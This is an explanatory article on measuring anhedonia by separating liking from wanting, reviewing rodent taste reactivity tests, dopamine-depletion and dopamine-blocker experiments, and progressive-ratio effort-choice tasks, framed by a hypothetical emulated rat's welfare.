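# Liking and wanting as separate measures of anhedonia: taste reactions, effort tasks and the welfare of brain emulations

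## What anhedonia means and why one test cannot measure it

Anhedonia is a loss of pleasure in things that used to be rewarding, or a loss of interest in them. Psychiatrists treat it as a core symptom of depression, and researchers look for something like it in rats and mice. Either loss can produce the same behavior. A person who stops cooking may no longer enjoy the food, or may enjoy it as much as ever but no longer feel drawn to make it, and an observer who only counts cooked meals cannot tell which.

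The same ambiguity would arise in a whole-brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular brain that is detailed enough to reproduce its behavior. Suppose researchers emulate the brain of a rat that used to press a lever for sugar, give it a simulated body and lever, and find that it presses for a while and then stops. The emulated rat may no longer enjoy sugar, or it may enjoy sugar as much as before but no longer want it. It may also have forgotten that the lever brings sugar, or its simulated forelimb may be faulty. Anyone responsible for its welfare would want to know which, since a rat that enjoys nothing may be in a very different condition from one that merely pursues nothing. The case is hypothetical, and any conclusion about it has to be inferred from experiments on living rodents and people, which do separate several of these possibilities.

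### The components of reward

Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, argued that "reward" covers several processes, which experimenters can separate by interfering with the brain. Much of the vocabulary in this field comes from these two psychologists at the University of Michigan.

Liking, or hedonic impact, is the immediate positive reaction to a reward as the animal receives it. Experimenters infer it from behavior. A rat with sugar water in its mouth rhythmically sticks out its tongue, much as a newborn baby does, and it gapes at bitter quinine. Wanting, or incentive salience, is the motivational pull of a reward or of a cue that predicts one. It makes an animal approach the reward and work for it. Reward learning is learning which cues and actions lead to which rewards. Felt pleasure is conscious enjoyment, which may or may not accompany a liking reaction.

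In ordinary speech, "liking" and "wanting" refer to conscious states. Berridge and Robinson explain in a footnote that they put the words in quotation marks to refer to underlying processes that normally produce those states but can run without them. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes an experiment that illustrates this. Cocaine users could press one button for an intravenous dose of cocaine or another for salt water. The dose was too low to produce any feeling of pleasure or any detectable change in the heart and circulation, and the users reported that both buttons were worthless. They still pressed the cocaine button more. When asked to explain this, the researcher Fischman said that the users often insisted they had sampled the two buttons equally.

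The users were working for something without feeling pleasure from it or knowing that they preferred it. It is harder to say whether they also had a liking reaction that they did not feel. In *Dissecting components of reward*, Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge (2009) gave two examples of unconscious liking: low-dose cocaine and the effects of happy faces flashed too briefly for people to notice. In 2024 Robinson and Berridge presented findings of the same two kinds as examples of unconscious wanting. A button press is consistent with either description. It is safer to define liking by the reaction and leave open whether anyone feels it, and with that definition the word doesn't need quotation marks.

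Wanting in this sense also differs from a considered desire, such as the desire to finish a degree. A considered desire involves an explicit goal and an expectation about the outcome, and according to Berridge and colleagues it depends largely on circuits in the cortex. Incentive salience depends more on structures below the cortex, needs no elaborate expectation, and attaches directly to rewards and their cues. The two can conflict, as when crack cocaine users search the floor for white granules that they know are not cocaine.

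Wanting also has to be separated from learning, because a cue that predicts food usually also attracts the animal. Berridge and colleagues describe rats that see a lever slide into the cage shortly before food arrives in a tray. Some rats learn to rush to the lever and sniff, nibble and bite it, while others learn to rush to the tray. Because the lever predicts the food equally well for both groups, its predictive value cannot explain why the lever itself has become attractive to the first group.

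### Wise's hypothesis and what became of it

Most of the experiments alter one of two chemical systems in the brain, dopamine or opioids. Dopamine is a neurotransmitter, a substance neurons use to signal to one another. Neurons deep in the midbrain release it in the nucleus accumbens and the neostriatum, forebrain regions involved in both motivation and movement. Food, sex and addictive drugs all activate this system, and so do cues that come before them. Experimenters can block dopamine's receptors with drugs such as pimozide, destroy the neurons with the toxin 6-hydroxydopamine, or increase dopamine signaling with amphetamine. Opioids include morphine and similar substances the brain makes itself. In a few small sites, including about a cubic millimeter of the nucleus accumbens, an opioid drug increases a rat's liking reactions to sugar. In most of the rest of the accumbens, the same drug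 makes the rat eat more without increasing those reactions.

In the 1970s and 1980s many researchers thought dopamine was the brain's pleasure chemical. The leading version of this view was the neuroscientist Roy Wise's anhedonia hypothesis. It rested partly on a 1978 experiment, which Wise (2008) later described in detail in *Dopamine and Reward*. Wise and his colleagues trained rats to press a lever for food and then tested them under the drug pimozide. In the first test the rats pressed as often as usual, or nearly so at the higher of two doses. Each rat had four tests, with two days of retraining without the drug between them. In each new test the rats started at a normal rate but gave up sooner than in the one before.

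One comparison group received no drug and, on test days, no food. These rats pressed about 200 times in the first test, then 100, 50 and 25, a decline much like that of the drugged rats. A second group received pimozide in their home cages on the first three test days and were tested with the lever under the drug only on the fourth. They pressed avidly, so repeated doses had not weakened them. The drug reduced pressing only in rats that had already tasted food under its influence. Wise inferred that the food was less enjoyable under pimozide. In 1982 he published a more general hypothesis, that blocking dopamine takes the pleasure out of food, sex and drugs, and out of the cues associated with them.

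The experiment's good controls rule out the idea that the drugged rats simply could not press. The inference that the rats lost pleasure is weaker, because the experimenters recorded only presses and did not measure enjoyment separately. A drug that left the pellets tasting as good as ever, but stopped each one from renewing the attraction of the lever and the food, would produce the same decline over the four tests. Defenders of the incentive salience account later added a step of this kind to their own theory to accommodate results like Wise's, so the 1978 data do not favor their account over his either.

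Wise later retracted the claim that dopamine blockade reduces pleasure, as Berridge and Robinson reported in 1998. He still thought dopamine mattered to reward, and his 2008 review gives it a very important role in reinforcement, the process by which rewards strengthen habits and preferences. The older idea still had supporters in 2016, when addiction researchers quoted by Robinson and Berridge wrote that reduced dopamine signaling dulls the sensitivity of reward circuits to pleasure. Robinson and Berridge judge that most neuroscientists who study emotion no longer hold this view, but they are the main advocates of the rival account and so hardly neutral.

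### Two losses under one diagnosis

A similar confusion arose in psychiatry. The French psychologist Théodule Ribot defined anhedonia in 1896 as an inability to experience pleasure. The American *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM) broadened the term to diminished interest or pleasure. In *Reconsidering anhedonia in depression*, Treadway and Zald (2011) pointed out that, under the edition then in force, a patient could meet the criterion by losing interest in hobbies, by "not caring anymore", or by no longer enjoying activities, and the record would be the same in each case. The current edition, DSM-5, still combines interest and pleasure in a single criterion, according to *The neurobiology of motivational anhedonia in patients with depression*.

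Treadway and Zald proposed dividing anhedonia into consummatory anhedonia, a reduced hedonic response to rewards received, and motivational anhedonia, a reduced motivation to pursue rewards. They intended these to correspond roughly to losses of liking and wanting. They also introduced "decisional anhedonia" for the condition's influence on how people choose between rewards. Terms vary between authors, and *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* lists "avolition" and "anticipatory anhedonia" as other names for the motivational loss.

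Clinicians noticed the difference between liking and wanting before anyone named it. Treadway and Zald cite the psychiatrist Donald Klein, who noted in 1987 that many depressed patients appeared to enjoy rewards within easy reach but complained bitterly of having no desire to obtain them. Those patients evidently still thought the rewards were worth having.

There is also some evidence that merging the two losses discards information. A diagnostic project in Rhode Island interviewed 1,523 people and compared how strongly various symptoms were associated with a diagnosis of depression. It used the odds ratio, which is the odds of the diagnosis among people with the symptom divided by the odds among people without it. Sad mood had the highest ratio, at 61.2, and "diminished drive" came second, at 50.1. The standard question about lost "interest or pleasure" reached only 29.7, even though lost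 interest or pleasure is a DSM criterion, and so counts toward the diagnosis, while diminished drive is not. Treadway and Zald reasonably found this striking. But an interview answer about drive is a poor measure of wanting, because people who report low drive may be tired or hopeless about their chances, or may have given up on things because they stopped enjoying them.

The common questionnaires have the opposite fault. Treadway and Zald reviewed the most widely used anhedonia scales and found that they measure the pleasure people take in positive things, with few or no questions about motivation. A patient like Klein's could score as healthy on such a scale.

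### Why pressing, eating and choosing cannot settle it

Most animal tests of reward record what an animal does to get the reward: how much it eats, which of two options it chooses, where it spends its time, or how often it presses a lever. Berridge and Robinson observe that these tests all measure wanting directly, while liking has to be inferred. This inference assumes that animals want things exactly as much as they like them. If that is true, lever pressing is a good index of liking. But lever pressing cannot be used to test the assumption, because a fall in liking and a fall in wanting would both reduce the number of presses. Learning, hunger and the ability to move also affect that number.

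Gencturk and Unal (2024), in *Rodent tests of depression and anxiety*, define construct validity as a behavioral test's capacity to measure the construct it is meant to measure. A count of lever presses can be accurate and consistent from day to day but still have poor construct validity as a measure of liking.

Food intake can even rise while liking stays the same or falls. Rats will eat avidly while a current passes through an electrode in the lateral hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain. Berridge and Robinson recount how Berridge and his colleague Valenstein tested whether the current made food taste better by scoring the rats' reactions to tastes while it was on. The positive reactions did not increase, and if anything the rats showed more of the reactions that normally go with bad tastes. An experimenter who had only weighed the food would have wrongly concluded that the rats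 liked it more.

Self-report is useful in studies of people, but it covers only the conscious part of the process and cannot be used with rats. *Measuring anhedonia* adds that self-report is poor at showing how much any unconscious process contributed to a person's answer.

A test that could show liking and wanting coming apart needs a separate measure of each. For liking, experimenters infuse a solution into the animal's mouth through an implanted tube and score the reaction, so that the animal has nothing to seek, choose or work for. For wanting, they measure how much work an animal will do before the reward arrives. With both measures in hand, the possible results for a single animal and a single reward look like this:

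| Reactions to the taste | Work for the reward | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | No anhedonia for this reward |
| Normal | Reduced | Motivational anhedonia, if the animal can still move and still knows how to get the reward |
| Reduced | Normal | Consummatory anhedonia |
| Reduced | Reduced | Both losses, or a loss of liking that has lowered wanting, or general illness |

The emulated rat that has stopped pressing the lever could belong in the second or the fourth row, because its lever record would be the same in either case.

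One result from the second row would not prove that liking and wanting are separate processes. Suppose there were only a single quantity, "reward value", and that pressing a lever required a lot of it while a few tongue movements required very little. A moderate loss would then stop the pressing but leave the tongue movements unchanged, and the animal would appear to have lost only wanting. To rule this out, experimenters need a second manipulation that changes the taste reactions but not the work. A single quantity with two thresholds cannot produce both results, which psychologists together call a double dissociation. Increases are informative too. If a treatment makes animals work harder for sugar without increasing their taste reactions, the reactions might be too insensitive to show an increase, but that explanation fails once another treatment increases them.

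Changing wanting alone is easier than changing liking alone. Berridge and colleagues report that the brain systems that generate wanting are more widespread than those that generate liking, and easier to activate. Several drugs and at least one genetic mutation change wanting without changing liking, but the opioid injections that increase liking usually increase eating as well. The closest result to a change in liking alone comes from rats that received an opioid in the accumbens site and an opioid blocker in the ventral pallidum. The blocker disrupted the increase in liking, while the increase in wanting largely persisted.

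## Dopamine-depleted rats that starve but still react to sugar

Rats that lose nearly all the dopamine in their forebrain stop eating. They can still walk, chew and swallow, but they ignore food under their noses and will starve unless someone feeds them through a tube. On Wise's anhedonia hypothesis, they ignore food because it no longer gives them pleasure. Berridge and Robinson suspected that the rats still liked food as much as ever and had only stopped wanting it. They checked this with the taste reactivity test, infusing tastes into the rats' mouths and scoring their reactions.

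### How the taste reactivity test works

The test comes from Steiner's research in the early 1970s, which described the faces that human infants make in response to different tastes. Babies react differently to sweet and bitter on the day they are born, before they could have learned to put on an expression for other people.

Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren adapted the method for rats and published it in 1978. In *Ingestive Classics*, a series from the Society for the Study of Ingestive Behavior, Grill recalls that he was studying rats with extensive brain damage that no longer sought out or approached food, so he could learn nothing from how much they ate. He implanted a tube in the front of the mouth, delivered tiny volumes of sucrose, salt, acid and quinine, and examined the video frame by frame. Rats with intact brains responded in two highly stereotyped patterns.

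In Berridge and Robinson's version, the experimenters run a thin plastic tube from inside the rat's cheek, beside the upper molars, to the top of its head, where they anchor it to the skull with dental cement. On a test day they connect the tube to an infusion line, place the rat in a transparent chamber and give it five minutes to settle. They then infuse 1 milliliter of solution into its mouth over one minute. A video camera with a close-up lens films the rat's face in a mirror under the floor, and the experimenters score the recording at a tenth of normal speed or slower.

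The scorers sort movements into three classes. The hedonic reactions are rhythmic tongue protrusions, tongue protrusions to the side, and paw licks. The aversive reactions include gaping, rubbing the chin, washing the face, flailing the forelimbs, treading with the paws, and moving around the chamber. The neutral movements, which are less reliable signs of whether the rat accepts the taste, are rhythmic mouth movements, letting the solution drip out, and the quick alternation of face washing and paw licking typical of grooming.

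Some of these movements occur singly and others in long runs, so a plain count would mostly reflect the runs. Rhythmic tongue protrusions come at six to eight a second, so six seconds of them would add about forty to the hedonic score, while a single sideways protrusion would add one. To avoid this, Berridge and Robinson count rhythmic tongue protrusions in two-second bins, and mouth movements and paw licks in five-second bins. Six seconds of rhythmic protrusions then count as three, and ten seconds of paw licking count as two. A gape, a chin rub or a sideways protrusion counts as one, and so does a whole bout of face washing or flailing. The totals are good for comparing groups of rats, but a score of six does not mean twice as much liking as a score of three.

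Scoring by hand is slow, and researchers have started to train software to do it. *Adolescent female rats recovered from the activity‐based anorexia display blunted hedonic responding* analyzed 360 videos with a neural network trained on frames that an experimenter had labeled as licks, paw licks, gapes, paw flails or body shakes. *Automatic quantification of disgust reactions in mice using machine learning* tracked the nose and paws of mice and trained a classifier to count disgust reactions. The classifier's totals correlated very closely with human counts (r = 0.97). This correlation is encouraging, but it would be just as high if the software missed a constant share of the reactions. *Cracking the Valence Code* used an infrared camera to film the faces of mice whose heads were held still while they received sucrose, weak salt water, a bitter solution or a shock to the tail.

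Software trained on human labels also repeats any mistakes in them, and the labels are least certain for hedonic reactions. A gape is large and easy to see, but a small tongue protrusion looks much like a mouth movement. In *The Ingestive Response Reflects Neural Dynamics in Gustatory Cortex*, Baas-Thomas et al. could not reliably tell the two apart on video, so they combined them into one category. They then recorded the electrical activity of a muscle that opens the jaw and used a classifier to divide these movements into three new subtypes. One reviewer objected that the behavioral labels still came from video, which may miss subtle or hidden movements.

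This uncertainty affects the older experiments, because Berridge and Robinson count tongue protrusions as hedonic and mouth movements as neutral. If the scorers made the same mistakes with every group of rats, they would not create a false difference between groups, but they would add noise, which makes a real difference easier to miss.

### Palatability, sensation or reflex

Sugar and quinine differ in both taste and pleasantness. A rat that reacts differently to them might be responding to either difference, but the test measures liking only if the rat is responding to pleasantness.

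Castro, Cole and Berridge (2015), in *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger*, describe cases that separate how something tastes from how a rat reacts to it. Sucrose and weak salt water taste very different, but rats prefer both to water and show similar positive reactions to both. Quinine and very strong salt water both make rats gape. However, when a rat's body is short of sodium, it reacts to very strong salt water as it normally would to sugar. Hunger increases the positive reactions to sugar, and a full stomach reduces them.

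People's reports change in similar ways. Berridge and Robinson note that people find sweet things more pleasant, but no sweeter, when they are hungry. People who got sick after eating a sweet food may find it unpleasant from then on, though they still describe it as sweet.

These reports count against an alternative proposed by Nader and colleagues, who thought that the reactions reflect a taste's sensory qualities. On their account, when a rat gapes at a sweet taste that has made it sick, the memory of the sickness causes something like an illusion of a bad taste. People with such aversions report no illusion, and there is no obvious reason to expect one in rats. Evidence from drugs also counts against the proposal. Drugs that act on opioid receptors change how pleasant people say food is, but naloxone, which blocks those receptors, does not change people's ratings of sweetness or stop rats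 from recognizing sucrose.

The salt example is weaker than the others because, as Berridge and Robinson accept, a sodium shortage may also change how intense salt tastes. However, the shortage also increases rats' positive reactions to a sour or bitter taste they had previously tasted together with salt, which a change in the taste of salt would not easily explain.

Wise raised a different objection, that the test only records whether a rat is ingesting or rejecting a solution, and so adds little to measuring how much it eats. Experiments on the amygdala, a structure deep in the forebrain, show that reactions and intake can change independently. A rat short of sodium normally drinks strong salt water. After damage to the central part of the amygdala, such rats did not drink it from a spout or swallow more of it when an experimenter infused it into their mouths, but their reactions to it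 still became more positive. Similarly, a full rat refuses further food but doesn't show more aversive reactions to it, even after swallowing up to a tenth of its body weight.

The reactions could still be reflexes. Circuits in the brainstem, which connects the rest of the brain to the spinal cord, produce the movements, and rats can make them without a working forebrain. In an intact rat, however, the forebrain influences which movements a taste produces. The clearest evidence comes from the ventral pallidum, a small region at the base of the forebrain. Castro and colleagues report that damaging its posterior half makes rats respond to sugar with disgust, and that temporarily silencing the neurons there has the same effect. These rats also stop eating. A rat that refuses food because it has stopped liking it therefore looks different in this test from one that refuses food for another reason.

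Berridge and Robinson claim only that a rat's tongue protrusions show how its brain evaluates a taste. These findings do not establish that the rat feels pleasure.

### Rats with almost no dopamine

Berridge and Robinson first applied the test to dopamine-depleted rats in *Taste reactivity analysis of 6-hydroxydopamine-induced aphagia* (1989). They injected the toxin 6-hydroxydopamine into the substantia nigra, one of two midbrain areas that supply the forebrain with dopamine, and the rats stopped eating. If dopamine helps sensations of all kinds trigger movement, as one theory held, the rats should have reacted less to every taste. If it makes rewards pleasant, as another held, the balance should have shifted from positive reactions toward aversive ones. The rats' reactions were essentially unchanged.

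The experimenters later pointed out several weaknesses in this experiment. The rats had lost 85% of their dopamine on average, and some researchers believed that the full effects appear only when the loss exceeds 90 or 95%. They also had not measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, which gets much of its dopamine from the other midbrain area, the ventral tegmentum. The remaining dopamine might have been enough to keep the reactions normal.

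For the 1998 study they injected the toxin at a point in the lateral hypothalamus where the fibers from both midbrain areas run close together. Twenty-eight rats received the toxin, and ten control rats received an injection without it. Each day they offered the rats cereal mash and ordinary chow, and they tube-fed diluted condensed milk and vitamins to any lesioned rat that was losing weight. Two of the 28 died and four began to eat within the first week. Twelve of the other 22 ate nothing on their own for the 17 days until the end of the first experiment, and the paper gives results only for these 12.

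The experimenters wanted to know whether liking survives when wanting is gone, so they left out the rats that ate. This is unlikely to have hidden a loss of liking, because the rats that recovered were presumably less severely damaged, and a loss was most likely to appear in the rats that remained.

After the experiments, the researchers measured how much dopamine was left in the 12 rats' brains. They analyzed the results for the whole group and again for the rats with the greatest losses. Each row of the table below covers a subset of the rats in the row above it.

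| Lesioned rats | Number | Average loss in neostriatum | Average loss in accumbens |
|---|---|---|---|
| All that ate nothing throughout | 12 | 90% | 74% |
| Those with over 98% loss in the neostriatum | 8 | 98.8% | 85% |
| Those with over 99% loss in both regions | 3 | 99.8% | 99% |

The first experiment compared reactions to quinine and to two strengths of sucrose, 0.3 and 1.0 molar (roughly 100 and 340 grams per liter). Each rat had one infusion a day for nine days, three of each solution. The 12 lesioned rats did not differ reliably from the controls in their hedonic reactions to sucrose, and both groups reacted more to the stronger solution. The groups also did not differ in their reactions to quinine, which were mostly aversive in both.

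The eight rats with the largest losses of neostriatal dopamine showed more hedonic reactions to sucrose than the controls, 5.9 on average against 3.3. The three rats with almost no dopamine in either region did not show this increase. Those three had slightly more aversive reactions than the controls to the weaker sucrose (3.0 against 1.4), but neither they nor the controls reacted aversively to the stronger one.

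The lack of a difference between the lesioned rats and the controls is informative because the test was sensitive enough to detect the lesioned rats' different reactions to the two strengths of sucrose. A small loss of liking could still have escaped notice in a group of 12, but it would not explain why these rats would starve next to a bowl of cereal mash, which the anhedonia hypothesis has to explain. If they had stopped eating because sugar no longer pleased them at all, their tongue protrusions should have fallen far below the controls'.

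There is much less evidence for the stronger claim that liking does not need forebrain dopamine at all. The group as a whole kept about a quarter of its accumbens dopamine, which may have been enough to support liking. Only the three most depleted rats provide direct evidence on this possibility. Their reactions look roughly normal, but three animals are too few to confirm this, and their extra aversive reactions to the weaker sucrose solution could be chance or a small real effect.

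### Whether the lesion disconnected the forebrain

The psychologist Jane Stewart suggested to Berridge and Robinson that the reactions might instead be normal because the lesion had cut the brainstem off from the forebrain's influence. If the forebrain no longer evaluated sugar as good, the brainstem would still produce tongue protrusions to sugar by reflex. The rats would have lost their liking for sugar, but the test could not detect the loss.

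Taste aversion learning can test this. When a rat becomes sick after tasting something sweet, it soon begins to gape at that taste. This change requires the forebrain and does not occur in rats whose brainstem has been disconnected from it. If the lesion had disconnected the two, the rats should have kept reacting to the taste as they did before they became sick.

Berridge and Robinson tested eight lesioned rats and seven controls with a mixture of saccharin and polycose, a carbohydrate that rats like. None of the rats had tasted either before. The experimenters infused the mixture into each rat's mouth and immediately injected lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. They repeated the pairing twice at two-day intervals. Two days after the last pairing, they infused the mixture again to see how the rats would react.

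Both groups reacted positively to the first infusion. By the final test, their hedonic reactions had fallen sharply and their aversive reactions had risen, and the groups did not differ reliably on either measure. Of the three most depleted rats, two stopped showing hedonic reactions and the third showed as many as before, but all three showed more aversive reactions.

The lesioned rats learned to gape at a sweet taste that was followed by illness. This is good evidence that the forebrain still influenced their reactions, since they could not have learned to do so without it. It also shows that dopamine-depleted rats could still learn to change their reactions to a taste, although dopamine was a leading candidate for the mechanism of reward learning.

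However, the learning only made a taste worse. The rats would have reacted the same way if their forebrains could still signal disgust but could no longer make sugar more pleasant. Berridge and Robinson acknowledge that they did not test whether learning could make a taste better, though they predicted that it could.

Their third experiment did test an increase in liking, but one that didn't come from learning. Diazepam, the sedative sold as Valium, makes normal rats eat more and show more hedonic reactions to food. If dopamine loss had left the rats anhedonic, the drug might have had less effect on them. The experimenters gave seven lesioned rats and five controls the drug on four consecutive days so that its sedative effect would weaken. They then compared the rats' reactions to the weaker sucrose after diazepam and after an injection of salt water.

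Diazepam increased hedonic reactions in both groups, and the increases did not differ reliably between them. In the three most depleted rats, the average rose from 4.65 to 14.3, but with so few animals the increase was not statistically significant. Aversive reactions were rare and did not change.

This result shows that the lesioned rats could still produce more hedonic reactions than they usually did. It is weaker evidence about the forebrain because, as Berridge and Robinson concede, diazepam appears to increase liking by acting in the brainstem, which might respond to the drug on its own. In reply, they assume that a forebrain biased toward aversion would probably have dampened the drug's effect. The assumption is plausible, and they support it by noting that other kinds of forebrain damage do make reactions more aversive.

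The two experiments therefore rule out a complete disconnection and make it unlikely that the rats had a generally anhedonic forebrain, but they don't directly show that the forebrain could still increase liking. Hunger would have been a sharper test, because it increases hedonic reactions to sugar only in rats whose forebrain is connected to the brainstem. If the lesioned rats had also reacted more to sugar when hungry, that would have answered most of the objection.

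### Drugs that block dopamine

The lesioned rats had lived without most of their dopamine for at least a week before their first test, so their brains might have adapted. Drugs that block dopamine receptors act too quickly for the brain to adapt in this way, and they leave the neurons intact, so they provide a partly independent check.

Treit and Berridge found that the dopamine blocker haloperidol neither reduced rats' hedonic reactions to a one-minute infusion of sucrose nor increased their aversive reactions to quinine. At about the same time, Parker's laboratory got results that supported Wise. Leeb, Parker and colleagues infused sucrose for ten minutes and found that pimozide, the drug Wise had used, reduced hedonic reactions. The reduction was greatest late in the infusion and when they repeated the test on successive days. Parker and Lopez reported that pimozide also increased aversive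 reactions to quinine.

The two laboratories then ran a joint study, which Peciña and colleagues published and Berridge and Robinson summarize. In the first minute of a sucrose or quinine infusion, pimozide generally left the rats' reactions unchanged. The reactions weakened only as the infusion continued or was repeated. When the infusions lasted equally long, the drug reduced aversive reactions to quinine and hedonic reactions to sucrose in the same gradual way.

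The earlier increase in aversive reactions was a measurement error. Rats on pimozide moved around less, so they spent more time in view of the camera, and the scorers saw more of their reactions. The increase disappeared once the researchers corrected for this. Automated scoring would not have prevented the error, because software can count only the reactions that the camera records.

Peciña and colleagues concluded that pimozide gradually makes it harder for a rat to keep responding but does not make sugar less pleasant. The best evidence for this is the normal first minute, since a rat that did not like the taste should show it at once. The later decline is more ambiguous, because a drug that gradually dulled both pleasure and disgust would also weaken both kinds of reaction. But the anhedonia hypothesis does not predict general dulling, which also would not explain the normal first reactions.

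Castro and colleagues cite this study as one of several in which reducing dopamine changed how much rats ate or how they licked at a spout, but not how they reacted to an infused taste.

### What the lesioned rats had lost

Berridge and Robinson concluded that the lesioned rats still liked food but did not want it. They inferred the liking from the rats' taste reactions and the lack of wanting from their failure to eat, which could have other causes, including a problem with movement.

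The rats could make many of the movements that eating requires. They moved their mouths and tongues normally during the infusions, and in other studies rats with similar lesions licked and stroked themselves at least as often as controls when grooming. In a study by Qian and colleagues, aphagic rats swallowed enough of three daily infusions to maintain their weight, but they generally swallowed less than normal rats and did not swallow more after going without food.

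An experiment by Tyrka and Smith on rat pups gives a better idea of what goes wrong. Drugs that block dopamine receptors did not affect how much sucrose the pups swallowed when it flowed directly into their mouths, but the pups drank less when they were placed in a shallow pool of it and had to keep lowering their heads to lap.

Berridge and Robinson think that each return to the sucrose requires wanting. Someone who favored a motor explanation could reply that dopamine helps animals start moving toward things outside the body, whether or not they want them. The taste reactions cannot settle this disagreement, because neither side expects dopamine loss to change them. The reactions do count against the idea that the animals refuse sugar because they no longer like it.

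The results also do not rule out a role for dopamine in liking. As Berridge and Robinson point out, a process can continue without dopamine even if dopamine normally contributes to it. *Dopamine activity encodes the changing valence of the same stimulus*, a more recent study, measured dopamine in the accumbens while tastes were infused into rats' mouths, and concluded that the signal changes when a taste goes from good to bad. But in the 1998 study, rats with very little dopamine still changed their reactions to a taste that had made them ill. The dopamine signal may therefore reflect the change in liking, or contribute to it, without being necessary for it.

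All three of the 1998 experiments also used tastes, so they do not show that a dopamine-depleted rat would still enjoy warmth, sex or company. They support the conclusion that a rat can refuse all food and still react normally to sugar in its mouth. By inference, an emulated rat's refusal to eat would not show that it had stopped liking sugar.

A rat that never eats also cannot show how hard it would work for a better meal, or whether it would settle for a worse one that was easier to get. To study those choices, experimenters need to deplete less of the dopamine, so that the animals keep eating.

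## Rats that choose between lever pressing and free food

The simplest way to measure how hard a rat will work for food is to keep raising the number of lever presses required until the rat stops pressing. A more informative way is to leave a second, free food in the cage and see what the rat does instead of working. John Salamone, a psychologist at the University of Connecticut, has used such choices since at least 1991, and most of the evidence comes from his laboratory.

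### How a progressive-ratio schedule works

On a progressive-ratio schedule, each reward, or block of rewards, requires more responses than the last. Randall, Pardo and colleagues (2012), in *Dopaminergic Modulation of Effort-Related Choice Behavior as Assessed by a Progressive Ratio*, used a version in which the requirement rises slowly. They kept rats hungry and trained them for several weeks to press a lever for small pellets high in carbohydrate. The first 15 pellets in a session required one press each, the next 15 two presses each, the next 15 three, and so on for up to 30 minutes. If a rat went two minutes without completing a ratio, the lever stopped working. The highest ratio the rat had reached by then is its break point.

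A rat that finishes ratio n has made 15 × (1 + 2 + … + n) = 15n(n + 1)/2 presses and earned 15n pellets. Finishing ratio 10 takes 825 presses for 150 pellets, and finishing ratio 5 takes 225 presses for 75 pellets. If a drug makes a rat stop after ratio 5 instead of ratio 10, its break point and pellet count fall by half but its presses fall by almost three quarters, so the same effect looks much larger in a count of presses than in a break point.

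Randall and colleagues chose 15 completions per ratio because pilot tests showed that rats would then press at higher ratios before switching to other food. The disadvantage is that the rats eat a lot as they press. A rat that stops after completing ratio 10 has eaten 150 pellets of 45 milligrams each, or 6.75 grams, and may be partly full, since a hungry rat eats only about 8 grams of ordinary chow in half an hour.

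### What the break point cannot show

Suppose a rat keeps pressing as long as the next pellet is worth more to it than the effort of earning it. If a pellet has value V and one press takes effort c, then earning a pellet takes effort c × n when each pellet requires n presses, so the rat stops when n reaches about V/c.

If V is 20 and c is 2, the rat stops near ratio 10. A drug that halves the pellet's value, V, lowers the break point to about 10/2 = 5. A drug that leaves V unchanged but doubles c, the effort of each press, also lowers it to about 20/4 = 5. The break point depends only on the ratio of V to c, so counting presses more accurately would not distinguish the two drugs.

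Real rats do respond to the effort required. Salamone, Correa and colleagues (2018) point out in *Dopamine, Effort-Based Choice, and Behavioral Economics* that experimenters can lower the break point just by mounting the lever higher, without changing the food. A loss of liking, a loss of wanting or a full stomach could also lower the break point by reducing the value V. Randall and colleagues concluded that researchers should not use a break point to measure the hedonic reaction to food without also measuring food intake or taste reactions.

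### Pellets for work, chow for nothing

In an effort-choice task, the animal chooses between a better reward that takes work and a poorer one that takes little or none. In Salamone's original version, a rat can press a lever five times for a pellet or eat ordinary laboratory chow, which it likes less, from the chamber floor. Untreated rats press for most of their food and eat only a gram or two of chow.

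Randall and colleagues combined the free chow with their progressive-ratio schedule, so that a rat has to keep deciding whether the pellets are still worth their rising price. In the simple model, it presses as long as the pellet minus the cost of earning it is worth more than the chow it could be eating:

n < (V(pellets) − V(chow)) / c

If a pellet is worth 20 to a rat, chow is worth 8 and each press subtracts 2, the rat switches to chow when a pellet takes about 6 presses. Without chow, it would keep pressing until a pellet took 10. Real rats behave roughly like this. When Salamone and colleagues added chow to the chambers of eight trained rats, the rats pressed much less.

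A break point with chow present is no easier to interpret by itself. In the example, the switch comes at ratio 3 if the effort of a press doubles, if pellets and chow both lose half their value, or if only the pellets lose value, dropping from 20 to 14. But the task also measures how much chow the rat eats. A rat that has lost its appetite should press less and also eat less chow. If only the pellets have become less appealing, the rat should prefer them less when both foods are free.

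Haloperidol blocks one family of dopamine receptors. In 32 rats, the highest of three doses (0.1 milligrams per kilogram) reduced the number of lever presses and the highest ratio reached, but the rats ate as much chow as before. Earlier tests in the same laboratory had shown that when pellets and chow are both free, this dose does not change how much rats eat or which food they prefer.

To see what a real loss of appetite looks like, the experimenters let the same rats eat freely from the night before a test. The full rats pressed less and also ate much less chow. Randall, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *The VMAT-2 Inhibitor Tetrabenazine Affects Effort-Related Decision Making in a Progressive Ratio/Chow*, later repeated the comparison with more drugs. The results of the two studies fit together:

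| Treatment | Lever pressing | Chow eaten | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haloperidol (blocks dopamine receptors) | Fell | No overall change | 2012 |
| Ecopipam (blocks a different family of dopamine receptors) | Fell | Rose | 2014 |
| Tetrabenazine (depletes dopamine) | Fell | No overall change | 2014 |
| Free food before the test | Fell | Fell | 2012 |
| AM251 and AM4113 (thought to suppress appetite) | Fell | Fell | 2012, 2014 |
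| MSX-3 (a mild stimulant) | Rose | Fell at the highest dose | 2012 |

Every dose of AM251 reduced chow intake, but only the highest dose reduced lever pressing. Haloperidol, by contrast, reduced pressing at a dose that did not change chow intake.

Rats on haloperidol eat more chow than usual in the five-press version, as expected if they are switching from work to free food, but as a group they don't on the progressive schedule. Randall and colleagues attribute the difference to a ceiling on how much rats can eat. On the progressive schedule, rats already eat 7 to 8 grams of chow without the drug, about as much as they can eat in half an hour. The four rats that normally pressed the most had room to eat more, and they ate 3 to 6 grams more on haloperidol.

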